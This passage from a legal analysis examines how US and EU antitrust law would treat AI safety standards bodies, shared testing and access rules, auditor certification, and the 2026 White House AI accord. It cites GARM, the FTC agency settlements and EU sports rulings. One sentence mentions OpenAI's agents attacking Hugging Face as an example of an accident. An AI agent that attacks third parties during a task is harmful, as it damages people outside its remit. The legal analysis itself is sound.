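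The advertisers filed their response in early November, arguing that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors (Perlman (2026), *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). The federation is no longer involved. It closed GARM within days of the original lawsuit, and in July 2026 WFA (2026) announced a settlement and said it would not restart GARM or form a similar initiative. The federation gave up the project even though it had won in the trial court, which suggests that a standards body needs money to defend itself even when its defence is good.

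### The advertising agencies' common floor

The FTC also challenged the same advertising standards by suing agencies, which buy advertising space for clients and compete with one another for that work. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed with eight states on 15 April against Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, alleges that the six largest agencies agreed on common "brand safety" rules through their trade association and later through GARM. The six handled about $81 billion, or 52 per cent, of the $155 billion spent through American media buyers in 2023.

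The agencies had produced two documents in 2018. A "floor" described content that should receive no advertising, and a separate framework graded other content as low, medium or high risk and let each advertiser choose. The FTC objects mainly to the floor. It says that without it, the agencies would have competed by offering clients different balances of safety, reach and cost. As evidence, it cites Publicis's plan to produce a better brand-safety guide after WPP published one.

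The case is stronger because a vice-president of the agencies' trade association said publicly that on brand safety "media agencies have to put competition aside", and a GARM document praised the agencies for choosing to "collaborate not compete on safety". AI developers often talk about safety in much the same way, and a claimant would quote those statements too.

The FTC also alleges that GARM wrote one of its definitions with a target in mind. GARM added "misinformation" to the floor in June 2022, months after its leader had suggested covering "willfully misleading" content and given the conservative website Breitbart as an example. For an AI standards body, the equivalent would be an email explaining that a new capability threshold would cover a particular rival's next model.

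All three agencies settled the day the FTC sued, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP from agreeing with other agencies to limit business with publishers because of their news or political content. WPP also may not use lists that exclude publishers for their political views unless a client expressly asks for one, and it may not offer that client's list to anyone else. The order lasts ten years, and WPP must accept a monitor for five years. WPP can still make ordinary business decisions on its own within those limits.

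The other large agencies accepted similar terms. In June 2025 the FTC approved Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of Interpublic on condition that the merged company not join in steering advertising based on political content (CNA's *Big ad agencies settle US FTC probe into alleged boycott*). The Omnicom order allows individual decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC and Eight States Settle With Ad Agencies Over Alleged Boycotts* (2026). Havas was the last of the six to settle, on 30 June 2026 (MediaPost's *FTC* (2026)).

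These settlements show what the current FTC will pursue, but they are weak evidence of what a court would forbid, because no defendant contested the theory before a judge. Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites* notes that only one commissioner voted for the April complaint, because the FTC had two members and the other was recused. Critics argue that advertisers and their agencies have a free-speech right to decide where advertisements appear.

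A standard that refused certificates to models with the "wrong" political answers would resemble this dispute much more closely than a standard for testing whether a model helps people make pathogens. In either case, a graded report would be easier to defend than a common minimum, because customers could choose how much risk to accept.

### Pressure through shareholders

The defendants in *Texas v. BlackRock* are investors rather than customers. Texas and other Republican-led states allege that BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard used their combined shareholdings in coal companies to cut coal production, and that this raised energy prices. The investors had presented their policies as action on climate change. The Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states.

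Vanguard settled on 26 February 2026 for $29.5 million. Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026) reports that it agreed not to direct the strategy of companies it invests in, threaten to sell its shares to influence them, or nominate their directors. It also promised to help the states with documents and witnesses. BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the case and had narrowed it by 2 November, but the judge let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of electricity consumers (Jarvis, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the investors broke the law.

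A standards body might be tempted to enforce its terms through investors in the same way, since a few large companies hold stakes in AI developers. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to AI Central, and Amazon has a large holding in Anthropic. One investor may tell a company to accept outside evaluators. But if investors with holdings in several competing developers agree to make all of them slow their releases, they could face the argument the states are making about coal.

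### Collective boycotts in the EU

The European Commission describes a collective boycott as an agreement among competitors to exclude an actual or potential competitor. It treats these boycotts as restrictions by object, so a small market share does not protect the members. A joint refusal to deal with a supplier, such as an evaluator, fits that description less clearly, but authorities could still examine it as a buyers' cartel or as a restriction by effect.

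*Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013) shows that having a good reason for a joint refusal to deal does little to excuse it. Three large Slovak banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange company, and not to open new ones. Akcenta competed with the banks in currency exchange but needed bank accounts to serve its customers. The banks said that Akcenta lacked the licence it needed in Slovakia. The Court of Justice held that this was irrelevant to whether they had restricted competition. Public authorities enforce licensing law, and the banks could have complained to them.

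The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers had refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs and ran their own tribunals to judge offenders. The Court held that the designers could not set up a private system to punish copying, even if copying was unlawful.

A cloud company that learns a developer has skipped a legally required test should therefore report it. The company can also apply its own terms of service, unless its dominance gives it special duties. If several cloud companies agree to cut the developer off, they will be in much the same position as the Slovak banks, particularly if they sell competing models.

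### Private bodies that control market entry

EU law places extra duties on bodies that decide who may enter a market while they, or their members, have an interest in the outcome. The Court of Justice applied them to professional training in *OTOC* (2013). Portuguese law required accountants to belong to a professional order, the OTOC, which made them take regular training. The OTOC reserved one type of training for itself and sold the other type while deciding which competing providers to approve.

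The Court accepted that the order might want to guarantee good training, but it could have done so with clear, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria that an outsider could review. Its rules instead shut competitors out of part of the market and put them at a disadvantage in the rest. The law had given the order the task of organising training, but that did not exempt it from Article 101.

In *International Skating Union*, the union targeted a new organiser of events through penalties on athletes. The union runs the main speed-skating competitions and authorises everyone else's. Under its 2014 rules, a skater who took part in an unauthorised event risked a lifetime ban. Two Dutch skaters complained to the Commission, which found an infringement in 2017. In December 2023 the Court of Justice agreed that the rules restricted competition by object, because nothing adequately controlled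 how the union used its power. It also supported the Commission's criticism of rules that sent disputes to arbitration in Switzerland, because EU courts could not properly check whether an award complied with competition law.

The Court decided *European Superleague* on the same day. Twelve football clubs had announced a new competition in April 2021, and FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, threatened to exclude the clubs and players who took part. The Court accepted that the two bodies could require approval for new competitions, but only under criteria and procedures that made their decisions transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. Without these, the approval rules restricted competition by object and were also an abuse of a dominant position under Article 102. Rules classified this way cannot be defended under the *Wouters* test, which allows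 some restrictions that serve legitimate public aims. The Court did not say that the Super League deserved approval.

### Refusing to certify a rival's auditor

Suppose three developers run a body that certifies auditors. Hospitals and banks have begun to buy only models that a certified auditor has checked. A fourth developer, which publishes its weights, hires a small auditor that has never worked for the other three. The body rejects the auditor for "insufficient frontier experience", so the fourth developer cannot sell to those customers.

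It is unlikely to help the founders much that their body neither audits nor sells models, whereas the OTOC sold training and the skating union sold events. The founders control the decision, and they gain if the fourth developer loses its auditor. The body is entitled to set demanding standards, because an incompetent auditor could miss a serious danger, but it has to show that this refusal follows from them.

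| Duty | A rule likely to fail | A better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | The body states the experience requirement after the auditor applies | Published criteria and a deadline for decisions |
| Objective | A good reputation among members | A practical test, such as finding faults planted in a model |
| Non-discriminatory | Two years of work for a founder | Comparable work for any developer, laboratory or public institute |
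| Proportionate | A permanent ban after one security lapse | Time to correct it, with suspension for serious lapses |
| Reviewable | The founders hear the appeal | Written reasons, an independent panel and access to the courts |

The body should also recognise equivalent certificates from elsewhere. A Dutch certification scheme for crane-hire companies prohibited certified companies from hiring extra cranes from uncertified ones, even if those companies met the same safety requirements in another way. The Commission objected that the scheme was not fully open and did not accept equivalent guarantees, and the General Court upheld its decision in 1997.

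The body also should not threaten to decertify auditors for working with developers outside it. Like the skating union's bans, that threat would deprive a competitor of something it needs by putting pressure on people who depend on the body. If the body is concerned that an auditor might carry secrets between clients, a narrower rule could require separate teams and secure storage.

An American court would first consider how much power the body has. Under *Northwest Wholesale*, the lack of an appeal process does not by itself make the refusal illegal. If customers freely accept any of several certificates, the auditor would probably lose. If the body's certificate has become essential, the auditor could argue for the per se rule, especially if the founders also persuaded customers to insist on that certificate. A judge who saw a plausible safety reason for the refusal would probably still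 apply the rule of reason. Proof that the auditor had failed a fair test would then support the refusal much better than a vote by its client's competitors.

Delay can do as much harm as a final refusal. If the fourth developer releases a model every four months and its auditor's appeal takes nine months, the developer misses two releases even if the auditor wins. The body could decide appeals within 30 days, or let the auditor work during the appeal under the supervision of a certified auditor that neither the founders nor the applicant chose.

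## Defending a restriction on safety grounds

A standards body that refuses a certificate or sets a minimum testing period will usually argue that its rule makes AI safer. An American court will consider that argument only if the body can restate it as a benefit to competition. In the EU the body can rely on safety more directly, but it has to prove the benefit and show that customers receive enough of it.

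### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

The main American authority is the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics barred them from giving a client any price information that would let the client compare engineers before choosing one. Clients had to choose on background and reputation and discuss the fee afterwards. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer had to withdraw.

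The society argued that bidding endangered the public because careful design is expensive, and an engineer who had won a job with a very low bid would be tempted to do inferior work. The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not need to.

The Court reasoned that the rule of reason covers only an agreement's effect on competition. The society's defence depended on the ban keeping prices up, since otherwise the ban could not have protected anyone from cheap work. The society was therefore arguing that competition was bad for engineering, and only Congress could accept that argument. The Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition improves quality and safety as well as price. The Court added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount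 to repealing the Act.

Much of the danger the engineers described fell on strangers, such as people driving over a bridge that someone else had commissioned. An AI standards body would therefore find the case hard to distinguish, because a model that helped someone make a pathogen would also mostly harm people who had never bought the model. The body could argue that the possible harm is far greater, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on the size of the danger.

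Individual clients remained free to ignore price when choosing an engineer, and Congress had even told federal agencies to use a method much like the society's. The Court said that one buyer's choice does not entitle sellers to impose that choice on every other buyer. Similarly, a government department may decide to buy only models that an outsider has tested for 20 days, but its policy would not entitle developers to agree to sell no other models to anyone.

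### Recasting safety as a benefit to competition

The Court left some room for safety rules. It accepted that ethical norms can regulate and promote competition, and noted that courts had upheld safety-related marketing limits that did not harm competition. Justices Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist would have left open whether professions could ever defend a restriction by citing benefits other than increased competition. The engineers also kept the rest of their code. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites their duty to put public safety first as an example of an enforceable standard that AI could follow.

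A standards body can recast safety as product quality, but arguing that cheap evaluations are bad evaluations would repeat the engineers' defence. The body does better to argue that a common method gives customers something separate firms could not supply, such as comparable results.

A more promising argument is that the restriction helps keep information trustworthy. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), dentists had restricted one another's advertising about discounts and quality. The Supreme Court observed that patients find it hard to check a dentist's claims, so the restrictions might plausibly help competition by preventing misleading advertisements. It voted five to four to send the case back for a closer look, and the FTC eventually lost.

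The third argument is that a market could not work without the agreement. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court applied the rule of reason to college sports because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on rules. But teams could play without the colleges' limits on televised football, and the Court struck those limits down. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court cited the engineers' case when it refused to give college sports special treatment for their social aims.

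AI customers have trouble judging quality. Suppose a hospital would pay $100,000 a year for a model it knew was safe and $40,000 for one it knew was unsafe. Half the models on sale are safe, but the hospital cannot tell which, so it offers at most $70,000. If a safe model costs $80,000 to supply, developers of safe models lose money and leave the market. A credible outside report showing which models are safe would make the sale possible, because the hospital would then pay up to $100,000.

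This gives a body a good argument for common reporting rules and for evaluators' right to publish unfavourable findings. It also supports rules on depth of access, if the body can show that black-box tests often miss problems that matter to customers. Such rules give buyers more information, whereas the Indiana dentists agreed to withhold it.

The argument is much weaker for a ban on selling untested models. If the hospital knows that a model is untested and still wants it at $40,000, it learns nothing from the ban. The standards body could reply that an accident with one model would scare customers away from all of them. A court might accept that as a harm to the market, but it would want evidence, such as examples of customers who left other developers after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

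### The four EU conditions for a minimum-access rule

Suppose the three developers with 40 per cent of model sales agree to give an outside evaluator grey-box access for at least 20 business days before releasing any model above a set capability level. Suppose an authority has shown that the rule restricts competition by effect, because it delays releases and raises prices. The developers must then prove all four conditions of the Article 101(3) exemption. The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines describe the evidence it expects, most fully in the chapter on sustainability.

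The restriction must bring **an improvement**, and the benefit must be "objective, concrete and verifiable". The developers would have to explain how longer and deeper testing makes models better, and estimate by how much. They could ask evaluators to test the same models for five days and for 20 days, with black-box and grey-box access, and count the serious faults that only the longer or deeper tests found. They would also need to show that developers fixed those faults before release.

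**Indispensability.** The Commission considers whether a restriction is indispensable before it considers consumers' share of the benefits, because it excludes the effects of unnecessary restrictions from that second assessment. In principle, each company should decide for itself how to achieve the benefits. An agreement may be necessary if the first company to act would bear costs that its rivals avoid, or if customers misjudge the benefits. Internal documents could help show this, such as a memo showing that a developer had cut a test short because a rival was about to release. But recent events suggest that an agreement is unnecessary, since Anthropic promised deep access on its own and OpenAI made a similar promise soon afterwards.

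The Commission also says an agreement is not indispensable for meeting an obligation the law already places on each company. The developers would therefore have to go substantially further than the AI Act requires, or meet its requirements faster or at lower cost.

**A fair share for consumers.** Customers must be no worse off overall. They include indirect customers, such as the patients of a hospital that uses the model. The Commission recognises three kinds of benefit:

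- Customers may get a better product, for instance an AI agent that deletes fewer files by mistake. Failure rates before and after the rule would be good evidence.
- They may value the product more because it harms others less. Surveys can measure what they would pay for this, but people often say one thing and buy another, and the Commission warns companies not to project their own preferences onto customers.
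- They may share in a collective benefit, such as a lower risk of a pandemic, whether or not they care about it when they buy.

Benefits to people outside the market count only indirectly, through what customers will pay to protect others. For collective benefits, the Commission counts the part that reaches the customers, and it expects the customers to overlap substantially with the people who benefit.

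Suppose the rule costs customers €200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by one in 10,000. If the disaster would cost Europeans €10 trillion, the expected benefit is €1 billion a year, but only the customers' share of it counts. If everyone benefits equally and customers make up 60 per cent of the population, their share is €600 million and the rule passes. If they make up 10 per cent, their share is €100 million and the rule fails, although society as a whole gains a net €800 million a year.

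Nobody can verify the figure of one in 10,000. If there are no data for a calculation, the Commission accepts other evidence that shows a clear and more than marginal benefit to customers. It particularly values reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations, so a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute should help more than the developers' own forecasts. The developers should still build their case mainly on faults that customers would notice, because they can measure those.

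**Remaining competition.** The last condition is the easiest to meet. Even an agreement that covers a whole industry can satisfy it if the companies still compete vigorously on at least one important aspect, such as price. The three developers would still compete on price and capability, and could also offer evaluators more access than the minimum.

### Whether AI safety counts as sustainability

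The Commission wrote much of this guidance for agreements on matters such as pollution and working conditions. It defines sustainable development broadly, as meeting today's needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Its examples include human rights, animal welfare, and resilient infrastructure and innovation. They do not include AI, but the list is open. A standards body could plausibly argue that the definition covers preventing an engineered pandemic or an attack on power grids, though ordinary product reliability would be harder to include.

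If the chapter applied, it would help in two ways. First, if companies can show that their main aim is sustainability, and that this casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the Commission will examine the agreement's effects before condemning it. This does not help companies that use a good cause to disguise price fixing or limits on output or innovation.

The second is a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards. Several of its conditions resemble those for ordinary standards, including an open and transparent procedure and access for latecomers. But participants may bind themselves to comply, as long as each remains free to do more and outsiders are not obliged to comply. The participants' combined market share must also be at most 20 per cent, unless the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality.

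With 40 per cent of the market, the three developers would have to rely on the test's effect on price and quality. The fee for a 20-day test is trivial for a large developer. The delay matters more, because customers would use an older model for up to a month longer. The Commission also excludes agreements that limit the participants' output, so a promise to release only two models a year would not qualify as a standard, though a promise to test every model before release might. An agreement to press competitors outside the scheme to withdraw untested models would be a restriction by object.

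The Commission gives an example of an agreement that would probably qualify for an exemption. After advertising campaigns fail, washing machine makers with almost the whole market agree to phase out their least efficient models, which account for 35 per cent of sales. People who would have bought those models pay at least €40 to €70 more, but the average buyer recovers the difference within two years through lower bills, and the remaining machines last at least five years. Buyers therefore benefit even without counting the environmental gains. An AI standards body would rarely have such clear figures.

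Commentators have found the chapter cautious. Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission kept its traditional approach while considering broader kinds of benefit. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), benefits outside the market play a very minor role, which disappointed people who had hoped for something closer to Austria's more generous approach. A PYMNTS column (2023) calls the treatment of collective benefits unclear and the burden of proof heavy. Both problems would be worse for AI, because authorities have less experience measuring the probability of a catastrophe than measuring water pollution.

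### Wouters and Meca-Medina

The Court of Justice has developed another defence, which takes some rules outside Article 101(1). In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that the ban could limit competition, but it also considered the ban's purpose of protecting lawyers' independence and duty of secrecy. A rule of this kind is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim, its restrictive effects are inherent in pursuing that aim, and it goes no further than necessary.

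In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged the anti-doping rules under which they had received two-year bans. The Court refused to exempt sporting rules as a category and applied the *Wouters* test to them. The swimmers lost because they had not shown that the rules were disproportionate.

This test is easier to pass than Article 101(3) because the body does not have to show that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. But the Court narrowed the test in the three sports rulings of December 2023, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* explains. The Court now describes the test as applying to rules that an association, such as a professional or sporting body, adopts for ethical or principled reasons. It also held that the test cannot justify a restriction by object.

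An authority must therefore classify the restriction before considering its purpose, and the classification can decide the case. Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court in *European Superleague*, treated UEFA's rules as restrictive by effect and found a legitimate justification for them, according to *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football*. The Court instead classified them as restrictive by object, which ruled out that justification.

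The Court claimed that this limit had been implicit in its earlier case law. In the Kluwer post, a lawyer who represented the complainants in the skating case calls that unconvincing and asks whether the defence is now practically obsolete. A month later, the Court applied the same limit to minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers. Steve Weatherill, commenting on the post, sees a new scepticism towards private regulators.

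Evaluators have a better chance than developers of using what remains of the *Wouters* defence. An association of evaluators that barred members from owning shares in the developers they assess would be regulating independence much as the Dutch bar did, though it would still have to persuade a court that AI evaluation is enough like a profession. Three developers that set testing rules for their own products are hard to describe as a profession, and they cannot use the defence at all if their rule amounts to a joint limit on output.

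### Whether the law undervalues preventing a catastrophe

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that antitrust law could hinder efforts to prevent a disaster. Competition may push developers to neglect safety even if all of them would prefer to be careful, because whoever slows down alone falls behind. An agreement could solve that problem. But if developers agree to pause work on models that fail a safety test, an American court might apply the per se rule, under which it would not consider how dangerous the models were. Felstead adds that even unfounded fears of an investigation can deter companies from lawful cooperation.

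The safety argument is hardest to rebut for disasters that would mostly hurt people other than customers. A small chance that a model will kill bystanders may not affect its price or sales, so a court that considers only market effects cannot take that risk into account.

Those who think existing law is adequate emphasize how much cooperation it already allows. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined 14 proposed forms of cooperation under EU law and concluded that carefully structured ones should not raise serious concerns. They also point out that companies already compete on responsible development and suffer commercially when they fall short. Brookings considers safety cooperation compatible with competition if it does not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition.

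The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published answers from unnamed antitrust experts on agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another said that the agencies lacked the expertise to weigh safety against competition, that the engineers' case arguably barred them from doing so, and that it would invite companies to cite many other social aims in their defense.

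These experts would address companies' fear of investigation with clearer guidance. One of them wanted governments to regulate the most advanced models directly, which would make a private agreement unnecessary. Felstead replies in effect that governments are a long way from the developers, so the developers may have to act first. He compares the shared-auditor design to sports that need agreed rules, and suggests it could qualify for the rule of reason if the tests were objective. The analogy is weak, because developers already sell models without any such agreement.

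Existing law seems adequate for access terms. Testing, publication and labelling can provide much of the safety benefit, and a standards body can defend them as useful to customers. Felstead's criticism is stronger for a joint pause by developers. An American court might refuse to consider their safety argument. In the EU they could present it, but they would need evidence that may not exist until after a disaster.

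### Narrower alternatives

If a body's safety argument has succeeded so far, a court will ask whether a milder rule would have worked. In the United States, the claimant must prove that it would have, and the Supreme Court said in *Alston* that companies need not use the least restrictive means imaginable. In the EU, the companies claiming the exemption must prove that it would not have. If nobody has tried a milder rule, such as a label, the lack of evidence hurts the claimant in an American court and the companies in a European one.

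| Restriction | Narrower alternative | Evidence that the alternative is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| No member releases a model without 20 days of outside testing | Members state how long and how deeply an outsider tested each model | Customers overlooked or misunderstood the statement in a trial |
| The testing rule covers every model | It covers models that might help with a specific danger, such as making a pathogen | Models below the threshold showed the same danger |
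| Evaluators jointly refuse short engagements | They mark short reports as limited in scope | Readers treated marked reports as full approval |
| An evaluator may work for only one developer | It uses separate teams and secure storage | Secrets leaked despite these precautions |
| All developers pause when one model fails | The evaluator warns the others, and each tests its own model and decides | A developer found the same danger and released anyway to keep up with rivals |

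The warning in the last row needs particular care because it could reveal a rival's release plans. The evaluator could describe the danger and how to test for it without naming the developer or giving a date.

A standards body can collect much of this evidence before it adopts the stricter rule. It could use labels for six months, ask hospitals and banks whether the labels changed what they bought, and record how many developers shortened their tests under pressure. If the results justify a binding rule, the body could set it to expire after a year unless new evidence supports renewing it.

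## Getting legal cover from authorities and legislatures

Even a standards body with a careful rule and good evidence may fear a lawsuit, so its founders may want assurance from a government before they begin. In the United States, an assurance that binds only the authorities leaves a large risk, because private claimants bring most antitrust cases and can win triple damages. The table lists forms of cover roughly from weakest to strongest.

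| Form of cover | Whom it binds | Private claimants | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement by officials (US and EU) | Nobody | Can still sue | Almost none |
| General guidance (US) | Nobody in law, though the agencies normally follow it | Can still sue, but a judge may find it persuasive | Often a year or more |
| Informal guidance letter (EU) | Nobody in law, though the Commission normally follows it | Can still sue | Usually months |
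| Business review letter (US) | Nobody in law, though the Justice Department normally follows it | Can still sue | Usually months |
| Petitioning immunity (US) | All courts and authorities | Lose if they attack a genuine petition | None |
| Legal compulsion (EU) | Courts and authorities | Lose if the law left the firms no choice | As long as the legislation takes |
| Statutory exemption (US) | All courts and authorities | Lose if the firms meet its conditions | Often years |

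### Encouragement and the White House accord

In the mid-1930s, small American refiners were selling surplus petrol very cheaply. The major oil companies organised a programme to buy the surplus and support the price. When the government prosecuted them, they argued that federal officials had known about the programme and approved it. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), holding that informal approval from government employees did not give the companies immunity because Congress had specified how to obtain it.

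The European Commission similarly fined French federations of farmers and slaughterers €16.7 million in 2003. During the mad cow crisis in 2001, they had agreed on minimum prices for beef and a temporary halt to imports, with strong encouragement from the agriculture minister. The Commission reduced the fines for some of them because of the minister's role, but it still found the agreement unlawful.

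AI developers now have encouragement from the US president. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

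The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Courts distrusted this kind of policing among competitors when dress designers ran private tribunals, and a president's approval does not suspend the Sherman Act.

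The promise to hire an outside auditor is easy to defend because it increases demand for evaluations and leaves each company free to choose its own auditor and terms. The regular meetings are riskier because the accord would not protect any agreement six competitors reach there on access, fees or release dates.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

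- By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a first compliance review by an independent board committee.

If six developers all hire auditors in December, the timetable is an innocent explanation for the timing, but it doesn't explain why all six offered five days of access at the same daily rate. The "minimum internal standards" raise a similar issue. The companies act separately if each writes its own standards, but adopting a common text would be an agreement and would need a fair procedure behind it. They could reduce the antitrust risk by asking the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write the common text after hearing from evaluators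 and smaller developers.

Encouragement from an administration makes a lawsuit by that administration less likely. But private claimants normally have four years to sue and federal prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so an agreement made in December 2026 could still lead to a lawsuit or prosecution under the next president.

### General guidance

Until recently, American companies could consult the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2000. The guidelines described two "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One applied if the participants together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. The other applied to research collaborations if at least three other independent organisations could do comparable work. Neither covered agreements that courts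 condemn per se or without a detailed look at the market.

The three developers in the earlier examples would not have qualified for the first zone because they made 40 per cent of model sales. Their joint laboratory for deception tests might have qualified for the second if three other developers had the staff and computing power to run a similar programme.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead explains that they thought the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and gave an outdated account of the Sherman Act. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidance. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that RAND, the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott and several others asked the agencies to cover AI security.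 In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, and the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted were still calling for such guidance in mid-November.

The most likely template for antitrust guidance on AI standards is a statement that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in April 2014, when companies hesitated to warn competitors about cyberattacks. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An example of such information is a malware signature, which contains no information about prices, costs or business plans.

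A statement for AI similar to the 2014 one would help a developer that finds a new way to defeat a model's safeguards and wants to tell its rivals quickly. It would do little for a body that sets access terms, because the number of days a developer gives an evaluator is a business term rather than a technical warning. An analysis on Mondaq also notes that the 2014 statement does not settle how far competitors may coordinate on release timing or the pace of development.

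Guidance describes how the agencies will use their own discretion, so private claimants and state attorneys general can still sue, although judges may find it persuasive. One of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance to legislation because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it as technology changes. That may be a drawback for companies that have built a standards body around it. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines after 24 years without replacing them.

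### Asking about one arrangement

A standards body can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a business review letter before it puts its rules into effect. It describes the plan in full and supplies the relevant documents. The department may ask for more information and talk to customers and competitors. It then says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, or declines to give a view, and publishes the request and its answer. The FTC offers advisory opinions through a similar procedure.

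A favourable letter covers only the conduct described in the request. If the body later doubles the testing period or adds a penalty, it needs a new letter. The department can also change its mind, as it did with IEEE. But it says it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared when the applicant had disclosed everything truthfully. That matters to executives who could otherwise face prison for price fixing.

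Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, while researchers may need to discuss a newly discovered danger immediately. But speed depends partly on the agencies' priorities. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and in early April the Justice Department cleared medical distributors' plan to work with the government on supplies.

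Waiting for a letter is also less of a problem for access terms than for urgent warnings, because a standards body might revise its testing rules once a year and can collect comments on the draft while it waits. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a natural applicant. It would be more likely to get a favourable letter if it asked about a voluntary testing standard with an independent appeals panel than about a ban on releasing untested models.

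Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, has said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. A meeting may help a standards body draft its request, but it gives the body no protection in court.

### Petitioning the government

Antitrust law allows competitors to jointly ask a government for a law that would help them and hurt everyone else. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railway companies had run a publicity campaign for laws against the trucking industry, partly through groups that only looked independent. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit companies from jointly trying to influence how laws are passed or enforced, even if they want to damage their competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it applied the same principle to lobbying executive officials.

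The immunity does not cover a sham, in which companies use the process itself to harm competitors and do not care about its outcome. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), trucking firms had allegedly opposed licence applications with or without grounds to keep rivals out of the market. The Supreme Court let the case proceed.

Petitioning the government is often the safest route for a body that wants a binding rule. The three evaluators in the running example would take a considerable antitrust risk by jointly refusing any job shorter than 20 business days, but almost none by jointly asking Congress to require that minimum, even though the law would bring them more work. Developers can likewise ask for a rule that makes every company delay release until an outsider has tested its model.

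The protection does not cover private action, so developers that agree to follow their proposal while Congress considers it have made an ordinary agreement among competitors. The body should therefore discuss what to ask the government for separately from what members will do in the meantime, with separate agendas and minutes.

### Protection under existing statutes

The founders of the planned authority modeled it on FINRA, but two cases about the New York Stock Exchange suggest that copying FINRA without federal supervision would lose most of the legal benefit. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms and refused to explain why. Federal law required the exchange to regulate its members, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no power to review this decision.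 The Supreme Court therefore applied the Sherman Act, and the exchange lost because it had given the firms no notice or hearing. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court exempted fixed brokerage commissions from antitrust law, although they were plainly price fixing, because the SEC had the power to review them and had used it.

A state government can also shield private conduct from antitrust law, but it has to supervise that conduct. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth and claimed the state's immunity. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) because no state official had supervised the decision. If California created a developer-run certification board by statute, the board would be protected only if state officials reviewed its decisions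 and could overturn them.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, federal officials can also organise "voluntary agreements" among companies to help meet a threat to national defence. Participants then have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The government must take part in the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in August 2020 for medical supplies. A White House that wanted to give its AI accord legal force could try the same procedure for tests of cyberattack or bioweapon risks, though stretching "national defence" to cover ordinary product reliability would be difficult.

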